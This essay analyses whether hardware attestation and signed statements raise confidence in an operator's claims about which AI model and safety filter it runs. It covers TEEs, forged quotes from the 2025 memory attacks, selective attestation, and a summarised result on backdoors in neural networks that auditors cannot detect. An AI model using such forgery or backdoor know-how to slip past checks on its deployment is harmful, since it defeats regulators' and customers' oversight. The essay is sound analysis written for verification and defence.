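# Do Attested, Signed Claims About AI Deployment Add Assurance Beyond Trust in the Operator?

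## What an attested signed claim says and who must be believed

Remote attestation checks what hardware and software a distant computer is running, using evidence that the computer's own hardware signs. In an attested signed claim, a company states something about an AI system it runs, signs the statement with a cryptographic key, and ties it to this evidence. Whether this adds much assurance beyond the company's word depends on which part of the statement one asks about.

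An operator, O, runs AI systems on its own servers. O states that model M, with safety filter F switched on, ran in data centre D, in country C, during a given week. The relying party is whoever acts on that statement, such as a hospital that sent patient records to O, the developer that licensed M to O for use in C only, a regulator, or a foreign government. None of them can see what the servers are running, and visiting D would not help much, because a rack of servers looks the same whatever runs on it.

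### What the relying party has without attestation

It has a contract, under which O pays if it breaks its promise. It may have an audit, in which an outside firm visits D, reads configuration records and reports on the days it looked. The law may punish false statements to customers or regulators, and O has a reputation to lose. All of these depend on somebody finding out that O broke its promise or made a false statement. *A Case for the Accountable Cloud* (Haeberlen, 2009) points out that the customer's computation runs on machines the customer cannot control, and that without solid evidence neither side can hold the other responsible. An honest O also needs such evidence to clear itself.

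An operator's reputation probably provides more assurance than security engineers like to admit. The essay *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, arguing that a cloud company has no business reason to steal from its customers because "one whistleblower destroys your multi-billion dollar business". The essay also notes that this argument fails for US national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient to mention the demand. The government issued over 11,000 of them in 2023. An operator under such an order keeps its reputation because its customers never learn of the order.

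O could also hand over signed logs. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, considers a nearly identical case, in which an operator under a regulatory duty states that it runs a particular audited model. If someone had swapped the model or disabled the safety filter, the logs could still be complete, well formed and correctly signed, because the software in doubt also writes the logs.

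### Hashes, signatures, nonces and measurements

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Changing one bit of the file changes the string completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash under a modern function such as SHA-256. O can therefore identify M exactly with 64 characters, but those characters don't describe M. The Trusted Computing Group is an industry body that writes specifications for security hardware. *Attestation in the age of AI*, an article it published in 2026, says that a software hash becomes meaningful only once it leads to something real, such as an audit of the code behind it.

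A digital signature uses a pair of keys, one that O keeps private and one that it publishes. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed the exact bytes of a statement. Once O has signed, it can hardly claim later that it said something else. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, a proposed internet standard of June 2026 by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, defines a signed statement as "identifiable and non-repudiable". It also warns that signers can make false statements, on purpose or by mistake, so a valid signature does not show that a statement is true.

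A nonce is a random number that the checking party generates and uses once. The machine has to include it in what it signs. If the checker sends the nonce at time $t_0$ and gets the answer at $t_1$, the machine must have signed between the two, so O cannot replay an earlier, more favorable answer. But as the IETF's *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026) explains, a new nonce forces a new signature without making the machine collect the other facts again, so a fact about the startup software may be months old when the machine signs it.

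A measurement is a hash of software or settings that the hardware records as they load. On many servers a small security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), keeps these records in special registers. Software cannot write a value of its choice into such a register. It can only extend it:

$$r_{\text{new}} = H(r_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function, $m$ is the hash of the component about to load, and the bars mean joining the two strings end to end. The final value therefore depends on every recorded component and on their order. On request, the TPM signs the register values, producing a signed result called a quote.

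The recording happens in stages. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader before starting it, the bootloader measures the operating system kernel, and the kernel can measure applications. Each stage has to measure the next accurately, which is why the first should be something O cannot rewrite. The engineers choose where measurement ends, and in most designs it ends well before the AI model. Sokolov notes that measuring the model file is an engineering commitment that not all deployments make. If O has not made it, the quote covers only the startup software, and the verifier has only O's word for M.

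A TPM records what loaded but does not protect it afterwards. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of the processor that does both. It encrypts the workload's memory, keeps out the machine's own operating system and administrators, and signs measurements of what it runs. This is harder for AI workloads because most of the computation happens on accelerator chips outside the main processor. The Trusted Computing Group reports that newer accelerators support an encrypted link that ends inside the protected environment, so the host operating system never handles unencrypted data.

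### One attestation, step by step

"Attestation" has two meanings in the standards. In one it is a signed statement that somebody has shown certain requirements to be met, which is what an auditor issues. In the other it is a check on signed measurements from hardware, and O's claim needs this second kind. The usual vocabulary for it comes from RFC 9334, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in January 2023. It is an informational document that fixes roles and messages and leaves the actual protocols to others. With the roles that Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, set out, an attestation of O's server goes like this:

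1. At the factory, the chip maker puts a private key into the processor and signs a certificate for the matching public key. The certificate is an endorsement, and the chip maker is the endorser.
2. Whoever built or audited the software supplies the measurements that an approved copy should produce. These are the reference values.
3. The verifier, a service that the relying party has chosen to trust, sends the server a nonce.
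4. The server, in the role of attester, collects its measurements, adds the nonce and signs the bundle with the built-in key. The bundle is the evidence.
5. The verifier checks that the certificate leads back to a chip maker it recognises, that the signature fits, that the nonce is the one it sent, and that the measurements agree with the reference values. It then signs an attestation result, which may be a bare pass or fail or something more detailed.
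6. The relying party checks the verifier's signature, applies its own policy and decides. The hospital sends its records, say, or the regulator accepts O's filing.

At step 4, the server hashes O's statement together with the nonce and places the result in a spare field that the chip's signature covers. Sokolov uses this method and calls it standard; Intel's SGX, an early TEE, has a field for the purpose. Nobody can then replace O's statement without invalidating the quote. O signs the statement, and the chip signs the evidence. The chip's signature ties O's sentence about country C to a machine in a certain state, but it doesn't show that the sentence is true, because the chip has no information about countries.

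A relying party, such as a customer, can obtain a verification result in two ways. In the passport model, the server gets a result from the verifier and shows it to anyone who asks. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the raw evidence and sends it to a verifier itself. The passport model is convenient for an operator with thousands of customers, but a customer may be shown an old result unless it requires a recent date.

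The relying party must trust the chip maker to have kept the keys secret in the factory, since anyone with a copy can forge evidence. It must also trust the supplier of the reference values to have examined the right software, and the verifier to apply the policy it announced. RFC 9334 lets one organisation hold several of these roles. If O runs the verifier and also supplies the reference values, most of the process depends on O's word. Critics object that even when the roles are separate, attestation only moves trust from one party to another. That objection is consistent with RFC 9334, which defines trust as a choice one makes about another system, and trustworthiness as a quality of that system that can inform the choice.

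### Isolation, measurement and custody

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* separates three things that discussions of TEEs often conflate: isolation, measurement and custody. Processor makers supply isolation, which keeps the machine's owner out of the workload, and measurement, which shows which software is running. Custody concerns who physically controls the machine, and the essay includes under it whether anyone has tampered with the hardware.

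Any of them can be present without the others. A TEE can isolate the wrong model. An ordinary server with a TPM can show that it started the right software while an administrator reads its memory. A machine can pass the isolation and measurement checks but be in the wrong building. One example in the essay is Google's confidential virtual machines. Google publishes their firmware, so someone can run it on a computer in a basement. The quote from Intel's TDX (a TEE for whole virtual machines) will look just like one from Google's data centre, because no signature from Google ties the chip to Google's premises.

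RFC 9334 allows for this gap. It notes that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, so a verifier may reasonably trust machines on its own premises and distrust identical ones elsewhere. It suggests that an owner run an endorser that vouches only for the owner's devices. Operators' custody endorsements follow the same idea. For O's claim, though, the owner is the party in question, so its endorsement that the machine is in D is just another statement by O.

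### The measured and asserted parts of O's claim

O's sentence therefore has a measured part, which hardware evidence can support, and an asserted part, which the reader must take on the word of O or somebody else.

| Element of the claim | Measured, at best | Asserted |
|---|---|---|
| Model M | The hash of the model file, if the deployment measures it | That this hash belongs to the model the auditor examined |
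| Filter F on | The filter's code and settings, on the same condition | That the filter catches what O promises |
| Data centre D | The identity of one particular chip | That the chip is in D and nobody has tampered with it |
| Country C | Nothing in an ordinary quote | The location, unless someone measures it by other means |
| The given week | That the machine signed after each nonce | What happened between one nonce and the next |

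The last row is weaker than it looks because a quote produced on Monday morning supports only a claim about Monday morning. A verifier that sends a nonce every ten minutes collects 1,008 quotes in a week, with 1,007 unverified gaps between them. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that a machine's state can change immediately after it produces evidence, so the verifier can only shorten the gaps to a length it is willing to accept. In many TEEs, the machine's own timestamps cannot fill the gaps because the only clock lies outside the protected area.

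The table also leaves out any other servers O may run, because O claims only that M ran with F on. O could attest one server with the filter on and run forty others with it off, and every quote from the attested server would still be valid. A hospital can deal with this by sending its data only to a machine that has just passed attestation. That doesn't work for a regulator, who wants to know about everything O runs and so needs some way to count the machines.

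### Assurance and accountability

ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the international vocabulary for this field, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, adapts the same definition and adds that assurance attaches to specific claims and comes from credible evidence. To ask what attestation adds is to ask about a difference, so the useful quantity is the justified rise in confidence that a claim is true, over and above what contract, audit and reputation already gave. Probability theory has a formula for it. For evidence $E$,

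$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{claim true})}{P(E \mid \text{claim false})}$$

Suppose the deployment measures M's file. If O had run some other model on that server, it could have produced a matching quote only by forging one, so the fraction is large, and the harder forgery is, the larger it gets. For the claim about country C, the fraction is 1 because the server would produce the same quote in any country. The relying party therefore learns nothing about the country, however good the cryptography.

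Accountability is the ability to prove who made a false claim. An older definition in NIST's glossary lists it as a security goal alongside integrity, availability and confidentiality. A plain signature provides much of it without special hardware. A public log that nobody can rewrite provides more, because O can no longer give the regulator one version and the hospital another. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues note that such a log does not stop signers from lying or withholding some of their statements, and their design does not cover the legal and reputational consequences of being caught. They do expect reputable signers to take more care over what they sign, and such care by O would also give the relying party some assurance.

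Suppose F was off on Wednesday, and a leaked configuration file shows it. If O signed the statement, the regulator can prove that O said F was on, and O's remaining defence is that someone stole its key. If the regulator holds only quotes from the hardware, it may have caught the problem on Wednesday, when the measurements stopped matching. But a quote identifies a chip, so the regulator would still have to show which company is responsible for it.

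## The arguments for and against, in theory

The weakness of an operator's report about its own system is that, in Sokolov's words, "the witness is also the suspect". He compares such a report to an aircraft crew's logbook. The crew may have kept it honestly, but an investigator who doubts the crew has to doubt the logbook too. The flight recorder is better evidence because its manufacturer sealed it and somebody other than the airline opens it.

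Sokolov argues that attestation makes a computer's measurements more independent of the operator, because a component the operator did not write takes them and an independent verifier reads them. The operator's own records are still useful because they show who authorised an action and why, which no chip can supply.

Independence matters more here than cryptography. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a simulated system that checks, before an AI agent runs, whether its model, tools and instructions match approved versions. The system does not sign its results. The paper explains that a signature would add nothing because no separate, untrusted party produces the measurement. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, similarly distinguishes between monitoring, which a regulator uses to learn what happened, and verification, which it uses to confirm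 that the monitoring report is true.

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) makes an economic version of the argument, about AI agents that hire one another based on published descriptions. A description is free to write, so a bad provider can copy a good one's word for word. Economists call such claims cheap talk. Buyers who can't tell the two providers apart place the same average trust in both, so good providers stop paying for reliability that earns them nothing. Mittal shows analytically, without new measurements, that buyers can start to tell honest providers from dishonest ones once overclaiming is unprofitable.

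O's bare statement about model M is cheap talk in this sense, because O can make it just as easily when it is false. With attestation, an honest O has to do some engineering, while a dishonest O has to defeat the hardware as well as deceive the reader. A signature works by exposing O to punishment for a false statement, so its effect has to be calculated separately.

### An illustrative calculation

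The figures here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose that O's contract, audits and reputation have left a relying party 90% confident that M ran with filter F on, which is odds of 9 to 1. O then says that it did. O always says so when it is true, but it would also say so 80% of the time if it were false. The formula for updating odds gives

$$9 \times \frac{1.00}{0.80} = 11.25, \qquad \frac{11.25}{1 + 11.25} = 0.918$$

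Now suppose O also supplies attestation. A valid result appears 98% of the time when the claim is true, and outages and botched updates account for the other 2%. If the claim is false, a valid result still appears 5% of the time, because O has found a way around the hardware. In the last row of the table, that 5% becomes 60%.

| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if the claim is true | Chance of seeing it if the claim is false | Confidence afterwards |
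|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond contract, audit and reputation | – | – | 0.900 |
| O's bare claim | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.918 |
| Valid attestation, hard to forge | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.994 |
| Valid attestation, forgeable 60% of the time | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.936 |

The high starting point makes the differences look smaller than they are in terms of remaining doubt. The bare claim leaves about a 1 in 12 chance that O's statement is false, attestation that is hard to forge leaves about 1 in 177, and forgeable attestation leaves 1 in 16. If O could forge the attestation 78% of the time, the relying party would learn no more from it than from O's word.

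A missing result is informative too. If O has promised attestation and none arrives, the relying party should multiply its odds by 0.02/0.95, which lowers its confidence from 0.90 to about 0.16. Before the promise, O's silence about its software would not have had that effect.

Attestation adds most when the relying party trusts the operator least. If the relying party starts at 50% confidence instead of 90%, the bare claim raises it to 0.556 and hard-to-forge attestation raises it to 0.951. But an operator that deserves only 50% confidence is also more likely to try forgery, which makes the 5% figure harder to believe. With the 60% figure, confidence rises only to 0.620.

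### Whether trust only moves

The 5% has to include every way to get a valid result for a false claim. O might extract a key from a chip, bribe someone at the factory, or persuade the verifier to accept the wrong measurements. Critics therefore say that attestation moves trust from O to the chip maker and the verifier. Sokolov, who favours attestation, agrees that it "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it".

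The chain of trust extends beyond the chip maker. Birkholz and colleagues note that a manufacturer may protect the chips' keys with other keys, which somebody must also have installed securely. They call these problems recursive and say that factories commonly address them with a mix of cryptography and physical security.

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) makes the classic argument that such a chain has no safe end. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described tampering with a compiler, the program that turns readable source code into something a machine can run. His altered compiler recognised the Unix login program and added a secret password to it. A second alteration recognised the compiler's own source code and put both alterations back in. He could then delete every trace from the source, so anyone who read it would find nothing wrong, but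 compiling it with the existing compiler would produce another compromised compiler.

Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects a user who runs untrusted code. He said hidden malicious code is harder to detect at lower levels of a system, and almost impossible to detect in microcode, the instructions inside a processor. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) depend on microcode. The subtitle of his lecture suggests that trusting the people who wrote the software may matter more than trusting a statement that it is free of Trojan horses.

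In his doctoral dissertation, David A. Wheeler described a way to detect a trap hidden in a compiler. A tester builds the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the result to build the same source again, and compares the output with the suspect compiler. The comparison exposes the trap unless the second compiler contains it too. Chips have no equivalent test. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) finds no scalable way to verify that a given piece of hardware matches its published design. Inspectors can audit the supply chain or take samples apart, but neither gives as much certainty as rebuilding a program and getting the same bits.

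Defenders of attestation can accept all of this and still reply that it matters who is trusted. The chip maker has no particular interest in whether O ran M or something cheaper. It sells the same chip to O's competitors, and it would put that business at risk by forging evidence for one customer. With attestation, O's dishonesty is no longer enough to produce a false claim. It also takes a second dishonest party or a technical break. This gain exists only if the two parties are independent.

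A verifier run by the operator is not independent of it. An essay on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, which supports confidential computing but also lists its failures, suggests using a verifier independent of the cloud company, such as the one Intel sells as a service. If the chip is also Intel's, the customer no longer relies on the cloud company for verification but relies on Intel for both the chip and the verifier. *TrustMee* (2026) proposes that chip makers sign the code that interprets evidence from their chips, and that the machines being checked supply this code to the verifier. The verifier's operator then doesn't have to write the code, but still runs the host software and holds the key that signs the result.

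A government can also compel separate companies to act together. theCUBE Research's *The Sovereignty Litmus Test* argues that the company that sets attestation policy and pushes updates decides what the evidence means, and that a court or security agency can order it to change the policy or the updates. The analyst who wrote it discloses that their own firm sells the alternative, AI that runs on the customer's infrastructure. The point is still fair for a foreign government, because O, the verifier and the chip maker may all be subject to the same legal orders. It matters much less for a hospital worried that O is cutting costs.

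Another reply, from Mittal, is to make the new trustee checkable. His argument applies only in part here, because by "attestation" he means a signed report from an outside party that has tested an AI agent. He says the attester should publish a test that others can repeat, which makes it more like a notary than a judge. A caller who distrusts every attester can run its own tests, and an attester can post a bond that it forfeits if it inflates a result. Mittal concedes that collusion is still profitable in the short run and that some abilities are too expensive to retest.

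Repeatable checking works on the reference values for O's claim if the source code is available and the build is reproducible, because anyone can then compile the code and see whether the published hash is right. It doesn't work on the chip maker's handling of secret keys, which nobody outside the factory can repeat. A hospital that distrusts every chip maker also has no test of its own that would show which model O ran. The objection is right that trust remains, so the relying party has to ask whether the parties it now trusts could plausibly be working with O.

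### A known model can still be unsafe

Even if every party in the chain is honest and the hardware correctly reports the hash of M, the relying party learns only which model ran, not whether M is safe or F blocks what it should. Unmitigated Risk makes this point about the TPM, which could report what booted but not whether it was good. The 2024 transparency framework says similarly that a backdoor in an approved firmware component would not cause a mismatch in the measurements, because the backdoored component is the expected one.

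One might hope that an auditor could examine the model once and settle the matter. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove that for one class of neural networks this hope fails. In their networks the first layer multiplies the input by a fixed random matrix, which compresses $n$ numbers into a smaller set of $m$. A dishonest trainer chooses the matrix so that it knows a secret vector $\mathbf{z}$. Adding $\mathbf{z}$ to any input $\mathbf{x}$ changes the input considerably and the output hardly at all:

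$$M(\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{z}) \approx M(\mathbf{x})$$

Somebody holding the secret $\mathbf{z}$ could use the backdoor to cause a false negative in a security system. The statistical distance between honest and backdoored models is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so when the compression is strong, an auditor with every weight and unlimited computing power can barely do better than guess. Finding comparable pairs of inputs without the secret is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions, and the trainer's advantage grows exponentially with $n/m$.

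The theorem holds only if the first layer stays frozen, the later layers do not stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs are whole numbers from a limited range. Developers do not normally build large language models this way. Earlier work covered language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues describe its constructions as far from practical. The result still shows that access to all of a model's weights cannot, in general, guarantee that the trainer left no backdoor in them, but it does not show that M has one.

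The construction also gives a reason to favour attestation. Its dishonest training run differs from the honest one only in how it generates the random numbers for the first layer. Inspecting the finished model reveals almost nothing about this difference, but evidence about the training run might reveal it if that evidence covered the code that generated the numbers. A hash of the model alone would not help.

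The more general reply is that an audit is more useful when users know which software is running. The transparency framework cites a published audit of Nitro, Amazon's system for isolating cloud workloads. That audit gives no technical guarantee that Amazon runs the designs the auditors examined. The framework therefore requires that outsiders be able to attest any component whose review they rely on. Otherwise users cannot confirm that they are getting the reviewed version, and nobody can clearly hold the reviewers to their assessment. Attestation also needs an audit, because without one it identifies a program that nobody has examined.

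It then sets out three levels of review. At the lowest level, the company's own reviewers sign an endorsement of each release and publish it in a public log, but outsiders can't see the code. At the next level, outside reviewers rebuild the program themselves, and at the highest, the source is open to anyone. None of these levels guarantees safety. Even open-source software with large communities around it has had serious flaws, such as Heartbleed and Log4Shell.

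Some researchers prefer to attest something closer to behaviour. The supercomputing paper *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes AEGIS, a system that attests whether an AI agent's observed actions stayed within limits derived from the job it was authorised to do. This answers part of the objection, but somebody still has to choose the limits, and an agent can do harm within badly chosen ones. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) argues that governance needs attestation of an agent's capabilities, because verifying the hardware it runs on is not enough. The scheme it discusses puts those capabilities into signed credentials, which leaves them in the asserted part of the claim.

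### The operator chooses what to show

O also decides which machines to attest. Suppose it claims that F was on across all its servers and sends a valid quote from one of them. O could have sent that quote whether or not the claim was true, as long as at least one server had F on. The two chances in the formula are then equal, and the relying party's confidence stays at 0.90. Although the hardware worked perfectly, the quote was evidence only about the server that produced it.

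Public logs do not prevent selective attestation. Mittal notes that a log exposes an attester who fabricates results but may not expose one who quietly chooses favourable tests. If an operator logs every quote from its good servers and none from the others, the log is complete for those servers but misleading about the whole deployment.

The cure is to let the relying party choose. Take an operator that runs 41 servers with the filter off on 40 of them. If the regulator picks a single server at random, it finds a bad one 98% of the time. With the filter off on only 4 of the 41, it needs a larger sample, and ten servers picked at random include at least one bad one with probability

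$$1 - \frac{31 \times 30 \times 29 \times 28}{41 \times 40 \times 39 \times 38} \approx 0.69$$

If O picks the ten, the probability is zero. A regulator could also assume the worst about any machine O declines to attest, which gives an honest operator a reason to attest them all.

Both methods need a complete list of the machines, and O is usually the party that supplies it. Some proposals for rival states are designed to account for every chip, but an ordinary regulator has no such count. It can, however, make O sign the list. "These 41 servers are all we use for this service" is an asserted claim that no quote can confirm, but if the regulator later finds a forty-second server, it can use the signed list to show that O made a false statement.

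### An unmeasured part limits the whole claim

O's original sentence named a country as well as a model and a filter. Suppose the relying party starts out 90% confident about the software and, separately, 90% confident about the location. If O merely asserts both, each rises to 0.918, and confidence in the whole sentence is $0.918 \times 0.918 = 0.843$. If O attests the software and asserts the location, the result is

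$$0.994 \times 0.918 = 0.913$$

That is a real improvement, but better hardware can add little more, since even unforgeable hardware would only raise the probability to 0.918. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the two parts are independent. The 0.918 ceiling doesn't depend on that assumption, because a statement can never be more probable than its least probable part. Several weak parts lower the probability quickly. Mittal gives the example of three AI agents working in a chain, each right 85% of the time, which produce a correct final answer only about 61% of the time. Three unmeasured parts of a claim, each 85% likely to be true, would lower its probability by the same amount.

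O's truthfulness about M is weak evidence that O is also truthful about the country, because O knew that the verifier would check M. A dishonest operator would tell the truth about M for that reason alone and lie about the location. A passed check is better evidence of O's honesty when O did not know which statement the relying party would check.

### What makes a lie unprofitable

So far the calculations have taken O's willingness to lie as given. Xu (2026), in *Distributed Security*, lists what a system needs in order to discourage it: a way to detect misbehaviour, a way to tell who did it, evidence that a third party can verify, and a punishment. Put as an inequality, lying pays when

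$$\text{gain} > P(\text{detection}) \times P(\text{proof of who lied}) \times \text{penalty}$$

Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that O would gain 10 by running a cheaper model than it promised and lose 100 if somebody proved it. The chance of detection is 0.1 without attestation and 0.3 with hardware evidence. The chance of proving that O made the false statement is 0.95 with a signature, but only 0.5 without one, because O can dispute the wording or say that a contractor wrote it.

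| | Detection | Proof | Expected penalty | Does lying pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | Yes |
| Signature only | 0.1 | 0.95 | 9.5 | Yes, barely |
| Hardware only | 0.3 | 0.5 | 15 | No |
| Both | 0.3 | 0.95 | 28.5 | No |

In this example, the hardware alone deters O and the signature alone narrowly fails to, but that result depends on the figures. A signature lowers the detection chance needed to deter O from 20% to about 10.5%, so if the chance of detection were 11%, a signature would be enough without special hardware. A signature may be the cheaper deterrent for an operator that whistleblowers and auditors already watch closely.

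The signature and the hardware also strengthen each other. The signature adds 4.5 to the expected penalty when detection is poor and 13.5 when the hardware is in place. Detecting lies is more useful if the regulator can prove who told them, and a signature matters little if nobody finds out that the statement was false.

Deterrence theory gives some reasons to be careful with this arithmetic. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender who faces several possible cyberattackers and sees only noisy evidence of who struck. It distinguishes three errors: missing an attack, detecting one that did not happen, and blaming the wrong party. In the model, reducing false alarms strengthens deterrence, but detecting more attacks whose source is hard to identify can weaken it. Attestation could have the same problem where several companies share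 a data centre. A failed quote shows that something was wrong with a chip, but each company can blame the others. If each has signed for its own machines, the regulator at least knows which company to investigate first.

False alarms could be a serious problem. If 2% of quotes from an honest server fail, a verifier that collects 1,008 of them in a week will see about twenty failures from that server alone. A regulator that punished every failure would punish honest operators, but if it got used to ignoring failures, it would lose much of its ability to detect real violations.

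Raising penalties is an alternative to improving evidence. The economist Gary Becker's theory of enforcement implies that a bigger penalty lets a regulator deter the same offence with less monitoring. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024) finds that this can fail when the monitor has not committed itself in advance. In two of the regimes it models, higher penalties do not reduce violations. Models of this kind usually explain this by the monitor checking less once it expects people to comply. A fixed schedule of attestation would make it harder to cut back on checks, as long as someone acts on the failures.

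Deterrence also changes the earlier calculation. The 80% chance that O would make a false claim assumed that O faced little or no penalty for making one. If O has to sign, and fears the penalty enough to make the false claim only 40% of the time, the relying party's confidence after hearing the claim rises to 0.957 instead of 0.918, without any attestation. This increase depends entirely on a penalty that somebody can impose. A foreign government that cannot fine O or take it to court should put the penalty at or near zero, which makes every row of the deterrence table zero or close to it. That government can still learn from hardware evidence, provided it believes the 5% figure.

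## What attacks on the hardware show, and why operators sign again

The illustrative calculation gave O a 5% chance of producing valid attestation for a false claim. A figure that low is reasonable only if it is hard to extract a signing key from a processor. In September and October 2025, researchers disclosed three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access to a server uses cheap equipment to defeat its trusted execution environment (TEE).

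### The attacks of 2025

WireTap, which became public on 30 September, worked against Intel's SGX on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the attack took under $1,000 of hardware and under 45 minutes. The researchers obtained a signing key and used it to forge quotes that passed Intel's standard verification library. They demonstrated the attack against four blockchain networks that rely on attestation. In one case, they used a forged attestation to join Secret Network's test network and received a secret reserved for attested machines.

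TEE.fail followed on 28 October and extended the result to the newer DDR5 memory and to Intel's TDX, for about the same money and in about 15 minutes. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) includes an account in which the attack takes three minutes and also requires control of the operating system's kernel. The same account lists Nvidia's accelerator protections among those defeated, along with Intel's and AMD's. The TEE.fail researchers forged a TDX quote containing nonsensical measurements, and it verified as "UpToDate", Intel's highest trust level. With a key that can sign such forgeries, O could sign the hash of model M while running something cheaper.

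Battering RAM also extracted secrets from protected memory, again on DDR4 machines. The network-testing company Keysight (2025) pointed out on 22 October that the two DDR4 attacks could not be tested on TDX because their equipment didn't fit DDR5 systems. Six days later, TEE.fail showed that TDX could also be attacked on DDR5 machines.

Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks of this kind from the threats their products are meant to resist. Intel did not enter TEE.fail or WireTap in the CVE list, the public catalogue of security flaws, and it cannot fix the memory-encryption hardware with a microcode update. AMD plans no firmware changes either. A machine therefore stays vulnerable for as long as the buyer keeps it. Sakurai (2026) notes in *TEE Anchor* that an earlier version of SGX for consumer computers resisted these attacks but went out of production, partly for performance reasons, and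 does not expect a robust hardware fix in 2026.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a physical attack that can also forge the evidence on TDX. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) lists the server version of SGX and AMD's TEE for whole virtual machines, SEV-SNP, among the affected products.

Some blockchain networks had let strangers join with only a valid attestation quote, so their responses to the attacks help show what relying parties do when attestation alone is no longer enough. Every network that published a response either already had another control on who could join or added one.

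### The machine's owner is the likeliest attacker

Schneier accepts that the attacks need physical access but replies that "that's exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against." The chip makers never promised protection against physical attacks. But commercial providers often present the technology as equal to running the work on one's own premises, according to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency. To be equal, it would have to resist physical attacks. ANSSI defines a physical attacker as someone with access to the server and gives a malicious cloud provider as its example.

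An intruder's main difficulty is getting to the machine, because large cloud companies employ armed guards, check fingerprints or faces at the door and film the premises around the clock. O controls access to its own data centre, so these measures don't stop it. It also administers the servers, so it already has the control over the kernel that the attacks require. O is therefore the party best placed to defeat attestation, which was supposed to let a relying party check O without trusting it.

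*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* offers a partial defence by arguing that a physical attack is "loud". Somebody has to buy the equipment, carry it past the guards, install it on a live system and collect the results, and anyone involved could talk. This is a good argument about a rogue employee, but it is weaker when O's management gives the order, and weaker still if O doesn't touch the servers in data centre D at all. O could buy another server of the same type, have two trusted engineers extract its key in a back room, and use that key to sign quotes for machines elsewhere.

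Keysight explains that each processor has its own key, so a theft compromises only that processor's identity, but a verifier cannot tell whether a quote came from the processor or from somebody who copied its key. If one key signed for all 41 of O's servers, a verifier that records chip identifiers would at least notice that they all appeared to be the same chip, but one that checks only the signature and the measurements would not.

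The effect on the earlier calculation depends on how many dishonest operators would go this far. Let $a$ be the chance that an operator lying about M would also mount a physical attack, and keep 5% for all other routes. A valid result then appears for a false claim with probability

$$1 - (1 - a)(1 - 0.05)$$

If $a$ is 0.2, this comes to 0.24, and valid attestation raises the relying party's confidence from 0.90 to 0.974. If $a$ is 0.6, it comes to 0.62, and confidence rises to 0.934, not far above the 0.918 from O's word alone. Nobody has measured $a$. It depends on how many people O would have to involve, whether they would keep quiet, and what O stands to lose. Part of the hardware's assurance therefore now depends on the same facts about O as O's reputation does.

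Some forgeries also work without physical access to the machine. *Mior* (2026) reports a software-only attack on SEV-SNP that lets a malicious hypervisor, the program that manages virtual machines, forge valid attestation reports. Chip makers can often fix software or firmware flaws with updates, but they can't fix the attacks on memory that way. *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn't*, the essay on the Unmitigated Risk blog, counts more than 50 published attacks on TEEs since 2017 but says this does not mean the technology is broken. That seems right for a relying party worried about careless administrators or other tenants on the same server, but it is less reassuring for one that suspects O itself.

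### Connections that end at another machine

A hospital that sends its records only to a machine that has just passed attestation also has to know that its connection ends at that machine. TLS, which secures ordinary web traffic, normally handles this with a certificate that proves the server's name. In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) examined two designs, Intel's RA-TLS and a draft internet standard, that use attestation evidence in place of the certificate.

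In both designs, the client learns what state a server is in but no longer has proof of whose server it is. Two machines with the same software and settings then look alike, and an attacker who controls the network can divert the connection from one to the other. IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), a draft on the risks of remote attestation, warns that in the worst case, an attacker who has the attestation key of any machine in the world can take a connection meant for a particular provider and redirect it to that machine. TEE.fail and WireTap showed that attackers can obtain such keys. The IETF draft attributes the problem to evidence that lacks a unique hardware identifier.

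In a relay attack, the client checks evidence from a genuine server but encrypts its data to a different machine. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) tested seven ways of binding evidence to a TLS connection during setup. The methods used random numbers from the client, the server's public key, a value derived early in the setup, or some combination of these. The paper modelled each method in ProVerif, a tool that searches an abstract version of a protocol for attacks, and found that none tied the evidence to the keys that later encrypt the data.

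News coverage conflated the two findings. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), for example, introduced the seven failures as diversion attacks. But Sardar and colleagues had already fixed diversion in the version of the protocol they started from, and relay attacks still worked.

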